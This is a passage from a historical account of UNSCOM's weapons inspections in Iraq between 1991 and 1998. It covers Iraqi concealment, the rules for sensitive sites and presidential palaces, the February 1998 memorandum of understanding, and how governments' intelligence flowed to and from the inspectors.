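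In August Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's military industry, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government, which could not know how much he would reveal, took Ekeus to Kamel's chicken farm at Haidar and gave him about 150 boxes of weapons documents that it said Kamel had hidden there. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Arms Sleuths Battle Iraqi Deceit* reports that Ekeus called this "a rare moment of confession" and thought the defection had forced it. On 17 August Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons and had made more progress on nerve agents and missiles than it had previously said.

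Scott Ritter, a former US Marine Corps intelligence officer who planned and led many of UNSCOM's searches, thought Kamel's technical information was limited. In a Yale oral history, Ritter and Sutterlin (1998), he argued that the handover was partly a clever defence, in which Iraq reduced Kamel's value as a source by giving the inspectors documents that were better than his testimony. He put the archive at 1.5 million pages.

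The boxes also contained evidence against the officials who had handed them over. One paper, dated 4 April 1991, the day after the Council passed Resolution 687, recorded orders from a "high-level Committee" telling the Al Atheer nuclear weapons plant how to hide its purpose. Iraq blamed Kamel for nearly all the deception that preceded his defection, but these orders came from a committee, and Aziz admitted that he himself had decided to deny the biological programme. In November 1995, three months after Kamel left, UNSCOM learned that Iraq had been secretly trying to import guidance equipment for long-range missiles.

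The secret destruction had left UNSCOM without a reliable starting figure, but its experts could still hope to find enough scrap and paper to work one out. Kamel's defection made them doubt what they thought they knew. Iraq had deceived them for more than four years, even while they were preparing to close files. It had also said it had no more documents, and then produced 150 boxes. When it repeated the claim after 1995, UNSCOM had no reason to believe it, and its analysts thought whole subjects were missing from the boxes.

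### The concealment mechanism

Early in 1996, UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq was hiding things, as well as what it was hiding. The Washington Institute linked the change to renewed Iraqi obstruction that winter, but the idea was older. Ritter said that Israeli intelligence officers had described Iraq's concealment system in papers they gave UNSCOM in 1994. UNSCOM's technical experts had searched the papers for chemical formulas and rocket technology, but nobody had followed up the parts about concealment.

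Iraq's concealment technique dated from the Gulf War, Ekeus told the Boston Globe (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). To protect its missile launchers from bombing, Iraq had put out decoys and driven the real launchers around the country on trucks. It then used the same method to hide papers and components, in what UNSCOM called the "concealment mechanism".

Iraq's concealment system began with early warning of inspections. According to Phillips (2002), in *Disarming Iraq*, Iraqi agents bugged hotel rooms and offices, tapped telephones and listened to UN radio frequencies. Phillips wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank that was arguing against a return to the old inspections, though he relied partly on former inspectors. He also reported that when Kamel met Ekeus in Jordan, Kamel recognised UNSCOM's interpreter as a spy he had planted himself.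 UN officials suspected that Iraqis assigned to the UN were passing on the teams' movements. Ritter blamed UNSCOM's member states too. He said, without offering documents, that some Russian inspectors reported to their embassy in Baghdad, which passed the information to Aziz.

The Iraqi minders who accompanied every team could delay it. When Ritter's convoy turned towards a site, their cars raced ahead and blocked the road. At the factories and laboratories that UNSCOM monitored routinely, staff couldn't find the keys to locked rooms, and some hid equipment after the inspectors arrived. UNSCOM admitted that such incidents were fairly rare in a period when its monitoring groups carried out more than 700 inspections. In June 1997 Iraqi officials aboard UNSCOM's helicopters endangered the people on board by interfering with the flights.

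The delay gave others time to remove things. Ritter said that Iraq had a standard routine for emptying a site in 15 minutes. He said small cells, typically of three trusted men, each hid one programme's materials without knowing about the other cells. The cells could get trucks and soldiers from the Special Republican Guard, the elite troops who protected the regime, without telling the soldiers what they were moving. When UNSCOM searched government and security offices around Tikrit, it learned that convoys under the Special Security Organization (SSO), which guarded Saddam Hussein, travelled without paperwork and passed through checkpoints unchallenged.

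UNSCOM had two main cases of concealment from 1991. Major Izzadin al-Majid, a Special Republican Guard officer, hid tools and parts for missile engines at his villa near Baghdad from July 1991 until March 1992, when the Guard took them away. UNSCOM learned of this from outside sources and later confirmed it. Iraq then said that Kamel had ordered it. The other case was at Al Alam, where Iraq said about ten trucks had delivered the engine parts for destruction. UNSCOM said more than 100 vehicles were there in the first week of July 1991. It did not say how it knew, though satellite photographs are the most likely source. The vehicles had left by 18 July, and UNSCOM saw no sign of destruction until 22 July. It never learned what they had carried, and Iraq denied that the episode had happened.

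The Washington Institute listed four services that took part in the concealment under the president's office: the Special Republican Guard, the SSO, the General Security Directorate and the Intelligence Service. According to Ritter, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, Saddam Hussein's secretary and head of his personal security, was in charge. "He is one of only three people who know where Saddam spends the night," Ritter told Lynch. An inspector who traced the hidden weapons to the people moving them would therefore also learn how the president's bodyguard worked. UNSCOM conceded to the Council that this put it "at the intersection of legitimate security functions in Iraq" and its own job.

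### Searches designed to be noticed

Ritter's methods were meant to remove the warning. On the night he arrived, he told the Iraqis only to be ready at eight the next morning for three groups, each with six vehicles and 18 people. Only he and one or two others knew the destinations. The drivers set off with sealed envelopes and opened them on the road. Three groups could reach several sites before staff at the first could warn the others, and each group surrounded its site before anyone asked to go in. Kay's handful of inspectors at Falluja could not have done this.

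Aerial photography showed UNSCOM what inspectors on the ground couldn't see. An American U-2 spy plane began flying for UNSCOM in August 1991. By October 1997 it had made about 380 flights, and the inspectors' own helicopters had flown about 950 missions. UNSCOM could request hourly U-2 passes over a site while a team was there. The United States did not allow inspectors to take U-2 prints into Iraq, so some chief inspectors navigated with hand-drawn maps. Ritter admitted that he often broke the rule. American analysts were used to studying fixed buildings, so in 1995 UNSCOM began taking U-2 film to Israel, where specialists had experience tracking small, mobile targets.

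The most unusual searches were meant to provoke a reaction from the Iraqis, not to find weapons. Ritter called this method "stimulate-and-observe". Sometimes he sent a team to a place where he knew there was nothing, then compared the Iraqis' reaction with their reaction at places he suspected. Inspectors noted number plates, the times that cars passed and who picked up a radio. If a missile official reached for his telephone just as someone answered one across town, Ritter treated this as evidence that they were working together. From 1996 he could also compare these notes with intercepted radio traffic.

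He searched files in much the same way. A linguist read pages aloud to him, and when something mattered he tossed the file aside so the officials wouldn't notice his interest. Later he asked them about the subject, let them produce a document to support their answer, and then brought out the one he had remembered.

These searches were lawful under Resolution 707 but harder to defend to the Security Council, because UNSCOM did not trust some members with its reasons and Iraq could claim that the inspectors were simply provoking it.

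Inspectors disagreed about how often they surprised Iraq. Ritter said that he had run hundreds of no-notice inspections, while a panel of former inspectors quoted by Phillips concluded that only about half a dozen of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had really surprised the Iraqis. The two claims may be closer than they look, because Iraq knew when Ritter had landed even though it often didn't know which address he would inspect. He said himself that Iraq went on alert as soon as he arrived. It could empty a building in 15 minutes, so it didn't need to know the address the night before.

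### Fifty minutes in central Baghdad

The wait at the Agriculture Ministry had lasted more than three weeks. Later waits were shorter but still long enough for Iraq to remove evidence. In March 1996 inspectors entered a site suspected of holding military documents a day late and reported that all the important papers were gone. In June 1996 Ekeus agreed to special procedures for sites that Iraq declared sensitive. A small team would enter once a senior Iraqi official had arrived, and Iraq had to freeze all movement inside until then.

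In September 1997 a combined chemical and biological team tested these rules at three sites in five days. On 13 September the inspectors arrived at a site that Iraq declared sensitive, and an inspector in a helicopter saw vehicles moving inside it. When he tried to photograph them, an Iraqi officer on board manhandled him. Four inspectors eventually entered the site and found signs that documents had been moved or removed. On 15 September Iraq also failed to stop movement at a second site, and the next day Butler protested in writing to Aziz.

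On 17 September the team went to a building in central Baghdad. Iraq declared it sensitive, and the inspectors waited 50 minutes for the senior official to arrive. From outside, they filmed people moving files and burning documents, then emptying bins of ash into a nearby river. Ritter estimated that Iraq needed 15 minutes to clear a site. The same day Aziz replied that the earlier incidents had been small and unintended, and that he had ordered his officials to follow the rules. Iraq's ambassador in New York blamed the incidents on logistical problems.

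These excuses might explain why a vehicle kept moving, but they are less plausible for burning files and getting rid of the ash, which takes some effort. The film did not show what was in the files. UNSCOM told the Council that it could not know, and that the burning had made the inspection worthless. The papers might have described weapons, or they might have been military secrets that the staff did not want foreigners to copy. That fear was reasonable, because six years earlier inspectors had read Iraqi documents to the State Department over the telephone.

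### What the inspectors could prove

By the end of 1997 UNSCOM could prove that Iraq's accounts of the secret destruction were false on several points, including the dates for the launchers. It had film of Iraqis destroying documents at a site under inspection. In September 1997, after some 15 months of denials, Iraq admitted that parts of the Special Republican Guard had protected hidden weapons material in 1991 and that parts of the Intelligence Service had been involved in secret purchasing. These admissions confirmed some of UNSCOM's reconstruction. Iraq still denied that the SSO had any role, and the account of secret three-man cells depended largely on Ritter.

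None of this proved that Iraq still had banned weapons in 1997. UNSCOM nevertheless told the Council in its October 1997 report that with full access it would very probably find prohibited items, and that Iraq's obstruction tended to confirm this. The inference was weak, because the services that had hidden missiles in 1991 also protected a ruler who feared a coup, and would have had reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of their offices even if the missiles were gone. UNSCOM was more careful in its 1998 account, calling the results inconclusive and saying the searches had added only circumstantial evidence.

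Iraq pointed out that Ritter had taken part in 28 inspections covering 475 sites without finding a hidden weapon or component. He replied that armed guards had turned him away from some sites and kept him outside others for six to eight hours. "Did we find a weapon, no," he told Sutterlin. "We proved they were lying." He also claimed that his teams had sometimes caught the Iraqis in the act but not told them, and that with proper access they would have found weapons. Nobody could test that last claim until American forces occupied Iraq in 2003.

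Iraq said that Kamel had organised the hiding before August 1995 and that nothing was left to hide. It said it had no records of destroying the remaining weapons because it had done so in secret. It regarded UNSCOM's "concealment inspections" as an excuse to get into the security services, based on tips from hostile governments. In a letter that the United Nations (1997) circulated that autumn, Iraq called the concealment mechanism a long series of lies spread under American influence. To settle the matter, it offered to receive a committee of experts from the Council's permanent members, excluding the United States.

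In June 1997, Amer Rashid, Iraq's oil minister, asked Ritter what he was really looking for. Ritter told him how many missiles and chemical weapons he thought Iraq still had, and Rashid explained why Ritter was wrong. Ritter found the explanation "very coherent" but did not believe it.

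## 1996 to April 1998: rules for sensitive sites and the dispute over presidential compounds

In March 1996 Iraq held inspectors outside five sites for up to 17 hours, according to the White House. In June an UNSCOM team asked to enter six sites, most of them connected with the Republican Guard or the Special Republican Guard, and Iraq denied it access to four, citing national security. On 12 June the Security Council unanimously demanded access in Resolution 1060, and Iraq refused again the next day. On 14 June the team sent up a helicopter, but the Iraqi pilot on board forbade it to fly over one of the blocked sites because the site was "sensitive", according to the chief inspector's report, which the United Nations (1996) circulated. That day the Council condemned Iraq and asked Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, to go to Baghdad to secure access for the inspectors.

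### The bargain of June 1996

Ekeus was in Baghdad from 19 to 22 June. Ekeus (1996), in *Lettre datée du 24 juin 1996*, told the Council that Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz had complained of a crisis of confidence. Aziz wanted guarantees for Iraq's sovereignty and security before he opened ministries, state security offices and certain military installations. Ekeus warned him in private that Iraq would suffer if the mission failed. The Iraqis rejected his first draft of a joint statement because they did not want to sign anything that condemned their own government. He rewrote it, and Aziz signed the new version on 22 June.

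In the joint statement, Iraq promised "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to every site that UNSCOM or the IAEA wanted to inspect. UNSCOM promised to fully respect Iraq's "legitimate security concerns". The two sides agreed to hold political talks every two months and speed up the work, so that UNSCOM could tell the Council that Iraq had met the conditions for lifting the oil embargo.

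Ekeus issued the entry rules on his own authority in a separate document, the modalities for sensitive sites. Once Iraq declared a place sensitive, it had to freeze all movement inside until a senior official arrived and a small group of inspectors could enter. Ekeus expected the rules to cover very few places. Iraq applied them to the sites of five organisations, which the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996) lists as the two Guards, the Special Security Organization and two other security services. UNSCOM suspected several of these organisations of hiding weapons.

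This was a crude form of managed access. Iraq could delay entry to a whole building instead of shielding a particular machine or file, and the delay protected banned documents just as well as unrelated secrets. The freeze on movement was meant to make up for the delay, but the inspectors had to enforce it from outside the fence.

The arrangement also did little to control the information inspectors gathered once inside. When a reporter asked whether the reference to Iraq's security was an empty phrase, Ekeus replied that his inspectors had strict instructions to attend only to the banned weapons (United Nations, 1996). The joint statement did not address who could see their notes and film. In September Iraq's foreign minister complained to the Secretary-General that the United States was using UNSCOM to collect military intelligence, and Ekeus rejected the allegation as baseless.

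Ekeus argued that he had no better option than the deal. He told the Council that if UNSCOM lost the right to inspect any site where it suspected weapons, it would be permanently unable to do its job. Years later he told the Iraq Inquiry, the British government's investigation of the 2003 war, that the rules had guaranteed inspections of sensitive sites, though with some delay. The US Department of Defense's *Why did UNSCOM Executive Director Ekeus agree to the sensitive site modalities*, a note declassified in 2011, gives a similar account of his reasoning. It adds that he thought the rules had also widened UNSCOM's rights, for instance to take samples of documents unrelated to banned weapons. But according to the same note, Baghdad later used the rules to delay and limit inspections of security facilities and ministries.

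Critics objected to the precedent, because the 1991 terms gave Iraq no right to special treatment for any building, yet it had obtained some within two weeks of shutting its gates to inspectors. In *Assessing the UN-Iraq Accord*, a critique for the Washington Institute, Eisenstadt (1998) argued that the promise to respect Iraq's "legitimate" concerns had laid the groundwork for the next crisis.

The rules for sensitive sites may well have shortened the delays inspectors faced, from up to 17 hours in March 1996 to 50 minutes in central Baghdad in September 1997, but people inside still had time to burn files.

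### Concrete pillars

Ekeus told reporters that the access problem seemed to be solved and that he had full confidence the agreement would hold. The agreement lasted less than a month. On 16 July Iraqi officials stopped a team led by the Russian inspector Nikita Smidovich on the road to a site, because the road passed through what they called "presidential areas". They stopped the team again two days later, and Ekeus ended the mission.

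Aziz blamed confusion on both sides and offered to be present if inspectors visited the site. A specially formed team went on 21 July and found a transport and communications facility of the Special Republican Guard. The Iraqis conceded that vehicle movements nearby might have looked suspicious. They said the vehicles had been carrying concrete pillars the size and shape of Scud missiles, and the team asked where the pillars were.

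In August Aziz asked UNSCOM to stop its inspections and interviews about concealment, at least temporarily. Ekeus wrote in his *Letter dated 3 September 1996 from the Executive Chairman* (Ekeus 1996) that he had refused. The modalities stayed in force, and Richard Butler inherited them when he became chairman in July 1997.

### Americans out, palaces closed

On 29 October 1997 a new standoff began over UNSCOM's right to use American inspectors. Ekeus had given way on inspectors' nationality for a single search in 1992. Iraq expelled the Americans in November, and inspections stopped for three weeks. Russia negotiated a settlement that ended the standoff on 22 November. Diamond and Leklem report in *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* that within days Baghdad was warning that places reflecting its sovereignty and security would be off limits to everyone.

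Butler went to Baghdad in mid-December with his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, and French, Russian and British members of the commission. The Iraqis divided the country's sites into five categories and barred inspectors entirely from one of them, "presidential and sovereign" sites. According to UNSCOM's chronology, Butler told the Council on 17 December that Iraq had never before declared this category off limits. That was true of the category, but Iraqi officials had used much the same argument in July 1996.

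Two days later, reporters asked Butler about the tours of presidential sites that Iraq was giving journalists, and he said he had not yet seen the videotape, according to a United Nations briefing note (1997). The tours weakened the claim that the compounds were too sensitive for outsiders to see, but Iraq could choose which rooms to show. On 22 December the Council again insisted on full access.

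In January Iraq returned to the nationality issue, announcing that it would bar Ritter's team because it had too many Americans. On 13 January the Iraqi escorts didn't turn up. The Associated Press' *Iraqi ploy keeps American-led arms team off the job* (1998) described Ritter waiting for them at the UN headquarters in Baghdad. The inspectors had the right to go without escorts, but guards were unlikely to open a security building to foreigners who arrived alone, so Iraq could stop an inspection just by withholding escorts.

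Butler withdrew Ritter's team on 16 January but left his monitoring staff in the country. When he returned to Baghdad a few days later, Aziz told him that Iraq had already disarmed, would not open its eight presidential compounds, and was ready for war if the refusal led to it.

### Thirty thousand troops and five surveyors

By mid-February the United States and its allies had sent more than 30,000 military personnel, 20 warships and 400 combat aircraft to the Gulf area, by Diamond and Leklem's count. Kuwait and Bahrain offered bases for strike aircraft. Russia and China opposed an attack, and Boris Yeltsin warned twice that it could lead to world war. France had said in January that it would not stand in the way, but by February it was siding with Russia and China, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Conflict Narrowly Averted in Iraq* (1998).

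The American government first presented the strikes as a way to make Saddam Hussein open the sites. After criticism in late January, it changed the aim to damaging Iraq's weapons plants and its ability to threaten its neighbours. The first aim was hard to achieve from the air, since bombs could destroy a palace but could not give inspectors access to the files inside.

Meanwhile Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, sent five people to map the compounds. Their findings appear in the United Nations' *Acting under Chapter VII, Security Council Endorses Memorandum of Understanding* (1998). The eight sites covered about 31.5 square kilometres, roughly a third of it artificial lakes. Radwaniyah, near Baghdad, made up more than half of the area. Most of the buildings were guesthouses and villas behind high walls. The surveyors found large office buildings only in the Republican Palace compound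 in Baghdad, which also housed the headquarters of a presidential battalion. At Iraq's request they went through one building there, Al Hyatt, which had apparently been a cause of the disputes with UNSCOM the previous September.

Iraq let the surveyors enter any building they had time for and take photographs from the ground and the air. This suggests that much of Iraq's objection was to UNSCOM rather than to foreigners in the palaces. On 11 February, Aziz had called UNSCOM "the adversary" and said that it should not be the judge. A survey was also much less threatening than a search, because the surveyors weren't looking for documents.

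Annan flew out on 19 February and met Saddam Hussein on the 22nd. He persuaded Iraq to drop its demands that UNSCOM see only certain sites and that the inspections have a time limit, which most reports put at 60 days. He and Aziz signed a memorandum of understanding on the 23rd.

### The memorandum, clause by clause

The memorandum has seven paragraphs and fits on two pages. Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*, sent the full text to the Council:

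1. Iraq reconfirmed that it accepted all relevant Council resolutions and would cooperate fully with UNSCOM and the IAEA.
2. The UN repeated that all its members were committed to respecting Iraq's sovereignty and territorial integrity.
3. Iraq promised immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access. UNSCOM undertook to respect Iraq's legitimate concerns about "national security, sovereignty and dignity".
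4. Special procedures would apply to "initial and subsequent entries" at eight named presidential sites. A Special Group of UNSCOM and IAEA experts and senior diplomats would carry out the visits under a commissioner whom Annan would appoint.
5. Everywhere else, UNSCOM's existing procedures would continue to apply.
6. Both sides would work faster and more openly, so that UNSCOM could report to the Council under the embargo clause.
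7. Annan would bring the lifting of sanctions, "obviously of paramount importance" to Iraq, to the Council's full attention.

In 1996 UNSCOM had promised to respect Iraq's security concerns. Paragraph 3 of the February 1998 memorandum of understanding added sovereignty and dignity. Objections on these grounds were much harder to test, because Iraq could call almost any search of a presidential residence an offense to its dignity. Inspectors could still argue that an objection was not "legitimate," as the paragraph required, but nobody had defined the word.

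Paragraph 5 kept Ekeus's 1996 rules in force for sensitive sites that were not presidential. At a briefing on 26 February, a reporter asked whether Iraq now had three sets of rules. Butler replied that there were basically two kinds of place, presidential sites and the rest of the country, according to the United Nations (1998). But he added that Ekeus's rules had partly failed because of how Iraq applied them, and that he and Aziz had agreed to improve them without renegotiating them, so in practice there were three sets of rules.

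The text gave Iraq no deadline for the end of inspections and no date for the end of sanctions. It also did not say how many "subsequent" entries there could be, or over how many years.

### "Severest consequences"

On 2 March the Council unanimously endorsed the memorandum in Resolution 1154, which Britain and Japan had drafted. The Council warned that Iraq would face the "severest consequences" for any violation of its duty to give access. The American ambassador, Bill Richardson, repeated the phrase and promised "certain punishment" if Iraq did not cooperate.

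The other members had voted for the text because they understood it differently. China, France and Russia insisted that it did not automatically authorise force and that the Council would have to decide again if Iraq broke its word. Brazil said the sponsors had assured members of this during the drafting. Japan, a sponsor, told the meeting that the text did not address automatic action. A week later Annan said on American television that he thought the United States would need "some sort of consultations" before it struck. The White House answered that it had already consulted at a very high level, and that it would take a very different view of using force if Iraq broke the agreement. Members had the same argument about Resolution 1441 in 2002 and 2003.

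### The March procedures

The detailed rules for the palaces followed on 9 March, in Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General*. The steps for an entry were these:

- Butler, or the IAEA's director general for nuclear matters, decided that a visit was necessary, chose the date and told the commissioner.
- The commissioner notified Iraq of the visit and of how many people were coming, at a time that Butler or the director general chose.
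- Butler and the director general picked the experts and the head of the team, with no upper limit on numbers. The commissioner added at least two diplomats.
- On arrival, the team behaved "in a manner consonant with the nature of the site". It listened to any Iraqi objection to entering a building, then made its own decision.
- The diplomats watched whether both sides were acting in good faith and reported to the commissioner, who could take matters to Annan.

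The diplomats had no veto. The rules set no minimum notice, so on paper Butler could still send a team to a palace without warning. The inspectors kept all their rights under the May 1991 letters, including photography and copying. Like the 1996 arrangement, the new procedures did not cover how UNSCOM would store, share or destroy unrelated information it gathered in the president's offices.

Annan chose Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who headed the UN's disarmament department, as commissioner. Butler had known him since they trained together as diplomats in Australia in the late 1960s, and was confident that they would not fall out.

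### What the parties thought they had won

Butler said that the memorandum strengthened UNSCOM. He objected when reporters called the diplomats chaperones, because they would also be watching the Iraqis. Diamond and Leklem noted that Butler had proposed such an arrangement in January, so he was partly defending his own idea. He had also just gained entry to places that Aziz had called absolutely closed.

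President Clinton accepted the deal cautiously, saying that "the proof is in the testing", and kept the strike force in the Gulf. Madeleine Albright, his secretary of state, called Iraq's retreat a step forward for the policy of containing Saddam Hussein. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, disagreed, saying, "It is always possible to get a deal if you give enough away."

Aziz told Iraqi television that Iraq had made "excellent political gains" and practical progress towards lifting sanctions. He credited the agreement to Annan's goodwill, not to the American and British forces. Annan, standing beside Aziz at the signing, had said that diplomacy worked when backed by force.

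Eisenstadt published a critique the day after the signing. He thought Iraq had learned that obstruction worked. He asked whether every inspector would need a diplomat before opening a closet, and he expected quarrels in the Security Council to spread to the inspections. He also thought Annan now had a stake in the deal and would be slow to rule against Iraq.

The early evidence supported Butler. From 6 to 9 March Ritter, whom Iraq had refused to escort in January, led searches of several sensitive sites, including the Defence Ministry, which no UNSCOM team had entered before. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Transformation in Iraq-UN Relations* (1998) reports that Butler called the access unprecedented, both in the places inspectors entered and in the number of people they could take. These short-notice searches followed the ordinary rules, which suggests that the threat of force and Annan's visit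 had changed Iraq's behaviour more than any new procedure had.

### Eight sites in eight days

The Special Group entered the presidential sites between 26 March and 2 April 1998. It had 20 diplomats, from countries including the United States, Russia, China, Sudan and Bahrain, and more than 70 experts under Duelfer. Dhanapala wrote the main report and Duelfer added his own as an appendix. Annan (1998) passed both to the Council in *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General*.

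Duelfer said the mission was not a search, "nor was it no-notice"; Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. The inspectors visited about 1,000 buildings to record the location and purpose of each. They called this a baseline survey, a term Iraq rejected. They also took soil samples and spot-checked documents and computers, mostly to establish that they could do so.

The inspectors found no banned material and very little else. Outside Baghdad there were no documents or computers. In the capital a few government offices still had some, but most buildings were empty, and staff had cleared the Republican Palace, including the president's own area. The Iraqis said they had moved everything out because they expected an attack. That is believable, since any government facing 400 combat aircraft would move its files. But the clearance would also have removed any evidence of weapons, and the inspectors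 could not tell from the empty rooms why they had been cleared.

The two reports differ in tone. Dhanapala wrote that both sides had behaved correctly and professionally. When keys were missing, the Iraqis often offered to break down doors, even steel ones. Aziz, oil minister Amer Rashid and Saddam Hussein's secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, attended most of the visits, so someone could settle arguments on the spot. Duelfer also praised Rashid and Mahmoud, but complained about the number of minders. Five or more Iraqis often accompanied each inspector into a building, and the convoys were sometimes over a kilometre long.

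Most of the arguments were about what the experts could record. The Iraqis objected to general aerial photography, satellite positioning equipment, detailed sketches of buildings, examination of computers and unlimited access to state papers. They worried about confidentiality, and the experts assured them that the information was "totally safe in the hands of UNSCOM". The objections were not all obstruction. Inspectors could use building plans and exact coordinates for return visits, but the American air force, which was still nearby, could also use them to choose targets.

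The sharpest dispute was over the helicopter. Duelfer refused to continue without aerial photographs, and instead of arguing with him, the Iraqis went to Annan's representatives and then to Annan himself. Annan backed UNSCOM and Iraq gave way, so Eisenstadt was wrong about him this time. But Duelfer worried that if the Iraqis could appeal over a chief inspector's head, the inspector would lose authority unless the Secretary-General supported him every time.

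Eisenstadt was more accurate about the diplomats. Iraq insisted that inspectors could not enter a building without a diplomat, although the procedures did not require this, and Duelfer accepted the condition for the first round only. Duelfer also reported that some diplomats had sided with Iraq in arguments with his experts, and that the Iraqis seemed to be raising spurious complaints to encourage this. The problem faded as the mission went on, but he expected it to return when inspectors came without warning.

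The diplomats also made surprise harder. A real no-notice search needs several small groups to enter different buildings at once. If each group had to include a senior diplomat, UNSCOM would have to fly people in from abroad, and Iraq would know from their arrival that a palace was next. Butler could have met the written minimum with two diplomats, but only if Iraq dropped its demand for a diplomat in every building.

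Iraq had not let the inspectors into these compounds before February, so they lost no element of surprise there by accepting the memorandum. It gave them maps, a precedent and a better idea of what the compounds were for. But it fell short of the rights the Council had given them in 1991, because they had accepted a month's warning to see empty buildings. Duelfer judged the mission a success on balance, but only as preparation for later searches.

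Iraq and UNSCOM disagreed about whether there would be any later searches. While the two sides were settling the exact boundaries of the sites, the team asked Iraq to promise 24 hours' notice of any change to them. Rashid refused to put this in writing because it would imply that UNSCOM had a continuing right of entry. He believed Iraq had agreed on 23 February to a series of visits that would end. Duelfer replied that long-term monitoring required continued access, and that he understood Annan to agree. Annan had persuaded Iraq to drop its time limit from the memorandum, but Rashid was now reading a limit into the words "initial and subsequent". The two men deleted the clause about notice, signed the note on the boundaries and left the question of continued access for later.

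## 1991 to 1998: how intelligence reached the inspectors and how it was taken through them

UNSCOM began radio eavesdropping in Baghdad in 1996 to find out how Iraq hid evidence. The United States took over the eavesdropping in the spring of 1998, at about the time UNSCOM's experts were promising Iraq to keep their records of the presidential compounds safe. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on 2 March that American intelligence had also hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera network without telling either of the commission's chairmen.

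UNSCOM depended on borrowed equipment from the start. Charles Duelfer, its American deputy chairman from 1993, told the Yale-UN Oral History Project (2000) that its staff had no maps of Iraq in 1991. The United States supplied them, and governments later lent aircraft, analysts and radios. How far each loan exposed Iraq's secrets depended on who owned the equipment, who saw the results first and who knew about it.

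### The U-2 and its film

Ritter joined UNSCOM in September 1991 to set up its Information Assessment Unit, an office at UN headquarters in New York that was not meant to become an intelligence service. He told the Yale-UN Oral History (1998) that the unit's first job was to receive what governments sent, above all prints from the American U-2 spy plane, store it safely, and do basic analysis for inspection planners.

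Ritter gives the fullest account of these arrangements, but he is not a neutral source. He ran several of them himself, and he gave the interview two months after resigning in protest at American policy. The US Defense Department had paid his salary since July 1995 because UN staffing rules prevented UNSCOM from rehiring him.

By his account, every U-2 request went through the American government, which paid for the whole operation. UNSCOM sent a list of targets to the State Department, which passed it to the Defense Department. The US Air Force flew the plane from Taif in Saudi Arabia and sent the film to Washington, where American interpreters studied it and wrote reports. UNSCOM then received prints and the reports. Later it also got the rolls of film, and interpreters it had brought in from other countries did their own analysis.

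Ekeus told the Yale-UN Oral History (2000) that his office notified Iraq of each of these flights a couple of days ahead. The notice gave a 14-hour window, the plane's entry point and the time it should leave, but not its targets. The pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command so that Iraq could not treat him as a spy if it shot him down. A Responsible Statecraft (2023) review of Ekeus's memoir notes that he commanded a plane that operated from an American base.

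Ekeus's command was limited because, although UNSCOM chose the targets, Washington set the conditions for flying. Iraq was supposed to acknowledge each announcement of a flight, and when it didn't, the United States would not let the plane fly without a heavy escort of combat aircraft. Ekeus then had to accept the escort or cancel the flight, and if he cancelled, Iraq could stop the whole programme by refusing to acknowledge the announcements. The arrangement Ritter described also placed no limit on what American interpreters could note about everything else in the photographs.

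UNSCOM also wasted much of this material. Ritter said that under a later head of the Information Assessment Unit, whom he considered not up to the job, hardly anyone looked at the pictures from the U-2 and the inspectors' helicopters unless Ritter himself or Nikita Smidovich wanted something in particular.

### Gateway, and what inspectors told their governments

Most teams gathered at UNSCOM's base in Bahrain before flying to Baghdad. The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran a separate centre there called Gateway, where they could brief inspectors securely. The United States paid for the centre and controlled it. The name came from centres that the United States had set up in Frankfurt and Japan to prepare inspectors for a missile treaty with the Soviet Union.

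At Gateway, a team could see satellite pictures within hours of the satellite passing over Iraq. Inspectors could study the pictures but had to give them back. The United States let only Americans see them until Ritter and others threatened to shut Gateway down and manage without it. After that, UNSCOM decided who needed to see them, and often included Russians and French. None of this was much of a secret, because the Iraqi embassy was just across a lagoon from the centre.

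Inspectors also passed information to the governments. Teams leaving Iraq stopped at Gateway for debriefing, and the governments' analysts at home studied what the teams reported and sent their conclusions to the Information Assessment Unit. UNSCOM had agreed to this and got useful analysis in return. But it saw only what the governments sent back, and it could not tell what else they had learned from inspectors who had just been inside Iraqi barracks and security offices.

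Each inspector signed a contract with Ekeus promising to report only to him rather than to their own government. A government that wanted information had to ask Ekeus, who decided how much to give. For example, he might release an inspection report after deleting the names of foreign companies that had sold equipment to Iraq. He had been firm about this since 1991, when inspectors read Iraqi documents to the State Department over the telephone.

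Ritter thought the rule was naive. He said every inspector on loan from a government gave it a private debriefing afterwards, as did many academics and people from industry. Ekeus accepted that some inspectors had talked, in breach of their contracts, but believed most had not, though neither man could have known the number. The American government's position was closer to Ritter's. Gellman reported that a senior official told reporters in January 1999 that the Americans on UNSCOM's teams had worked only for UNSCOM and had not reported separately, but that Washington had debriefed them "afterwards, of course".

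These debriefings could cover a wide range of subjects. Sutterlin read Ritter part of an Iraqi complaint from September 1998, which accused his teams of examining maps of troop movements, methods of encryption, telecommunications networks and the letters of security officers. "I did everything they said there," Ritter replied, and added that he had done more. He argued that Iraq had left him no choice, because to show that the Special Republican Guard had lent trucks and soldiers to move documents, he first had to learn what the Guard did on a normal day, which meant reading its logbooks.

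Ritter did take precautions. If a file dealt with the president's protection, he and the Iraqis agreed on a way for him to read only what he needed. At the Defence Ministry in March 1998, he made Amer Rashid, the oil minister, concede that inspectors could go anywhere. He then toured the building with Rashid, agreed to keep his team out of the defence minister's and chief of staff's offices, and sent only three people to another sensitive spot. Ritter had to improvise this managed access because the 1996 rules covered entry to buildings but not what inspectors read inside.

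Ritter also kept his reports out of UNSCOM's files and showed them only to the chairman, so that colleagues from unfriendly governments would not see them. But with the chairman's permission, he took his analysis of the Special Republican Guard to experts in Israel, the United States and Britain, so his precautions mostly kept Iraq's secrets from the governments least likely to use them against Iraq. When Sutterlin asked whether the information would have been valuable to the three governments, Ritter said it would be extremely naive to think otherwise.

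### Israel

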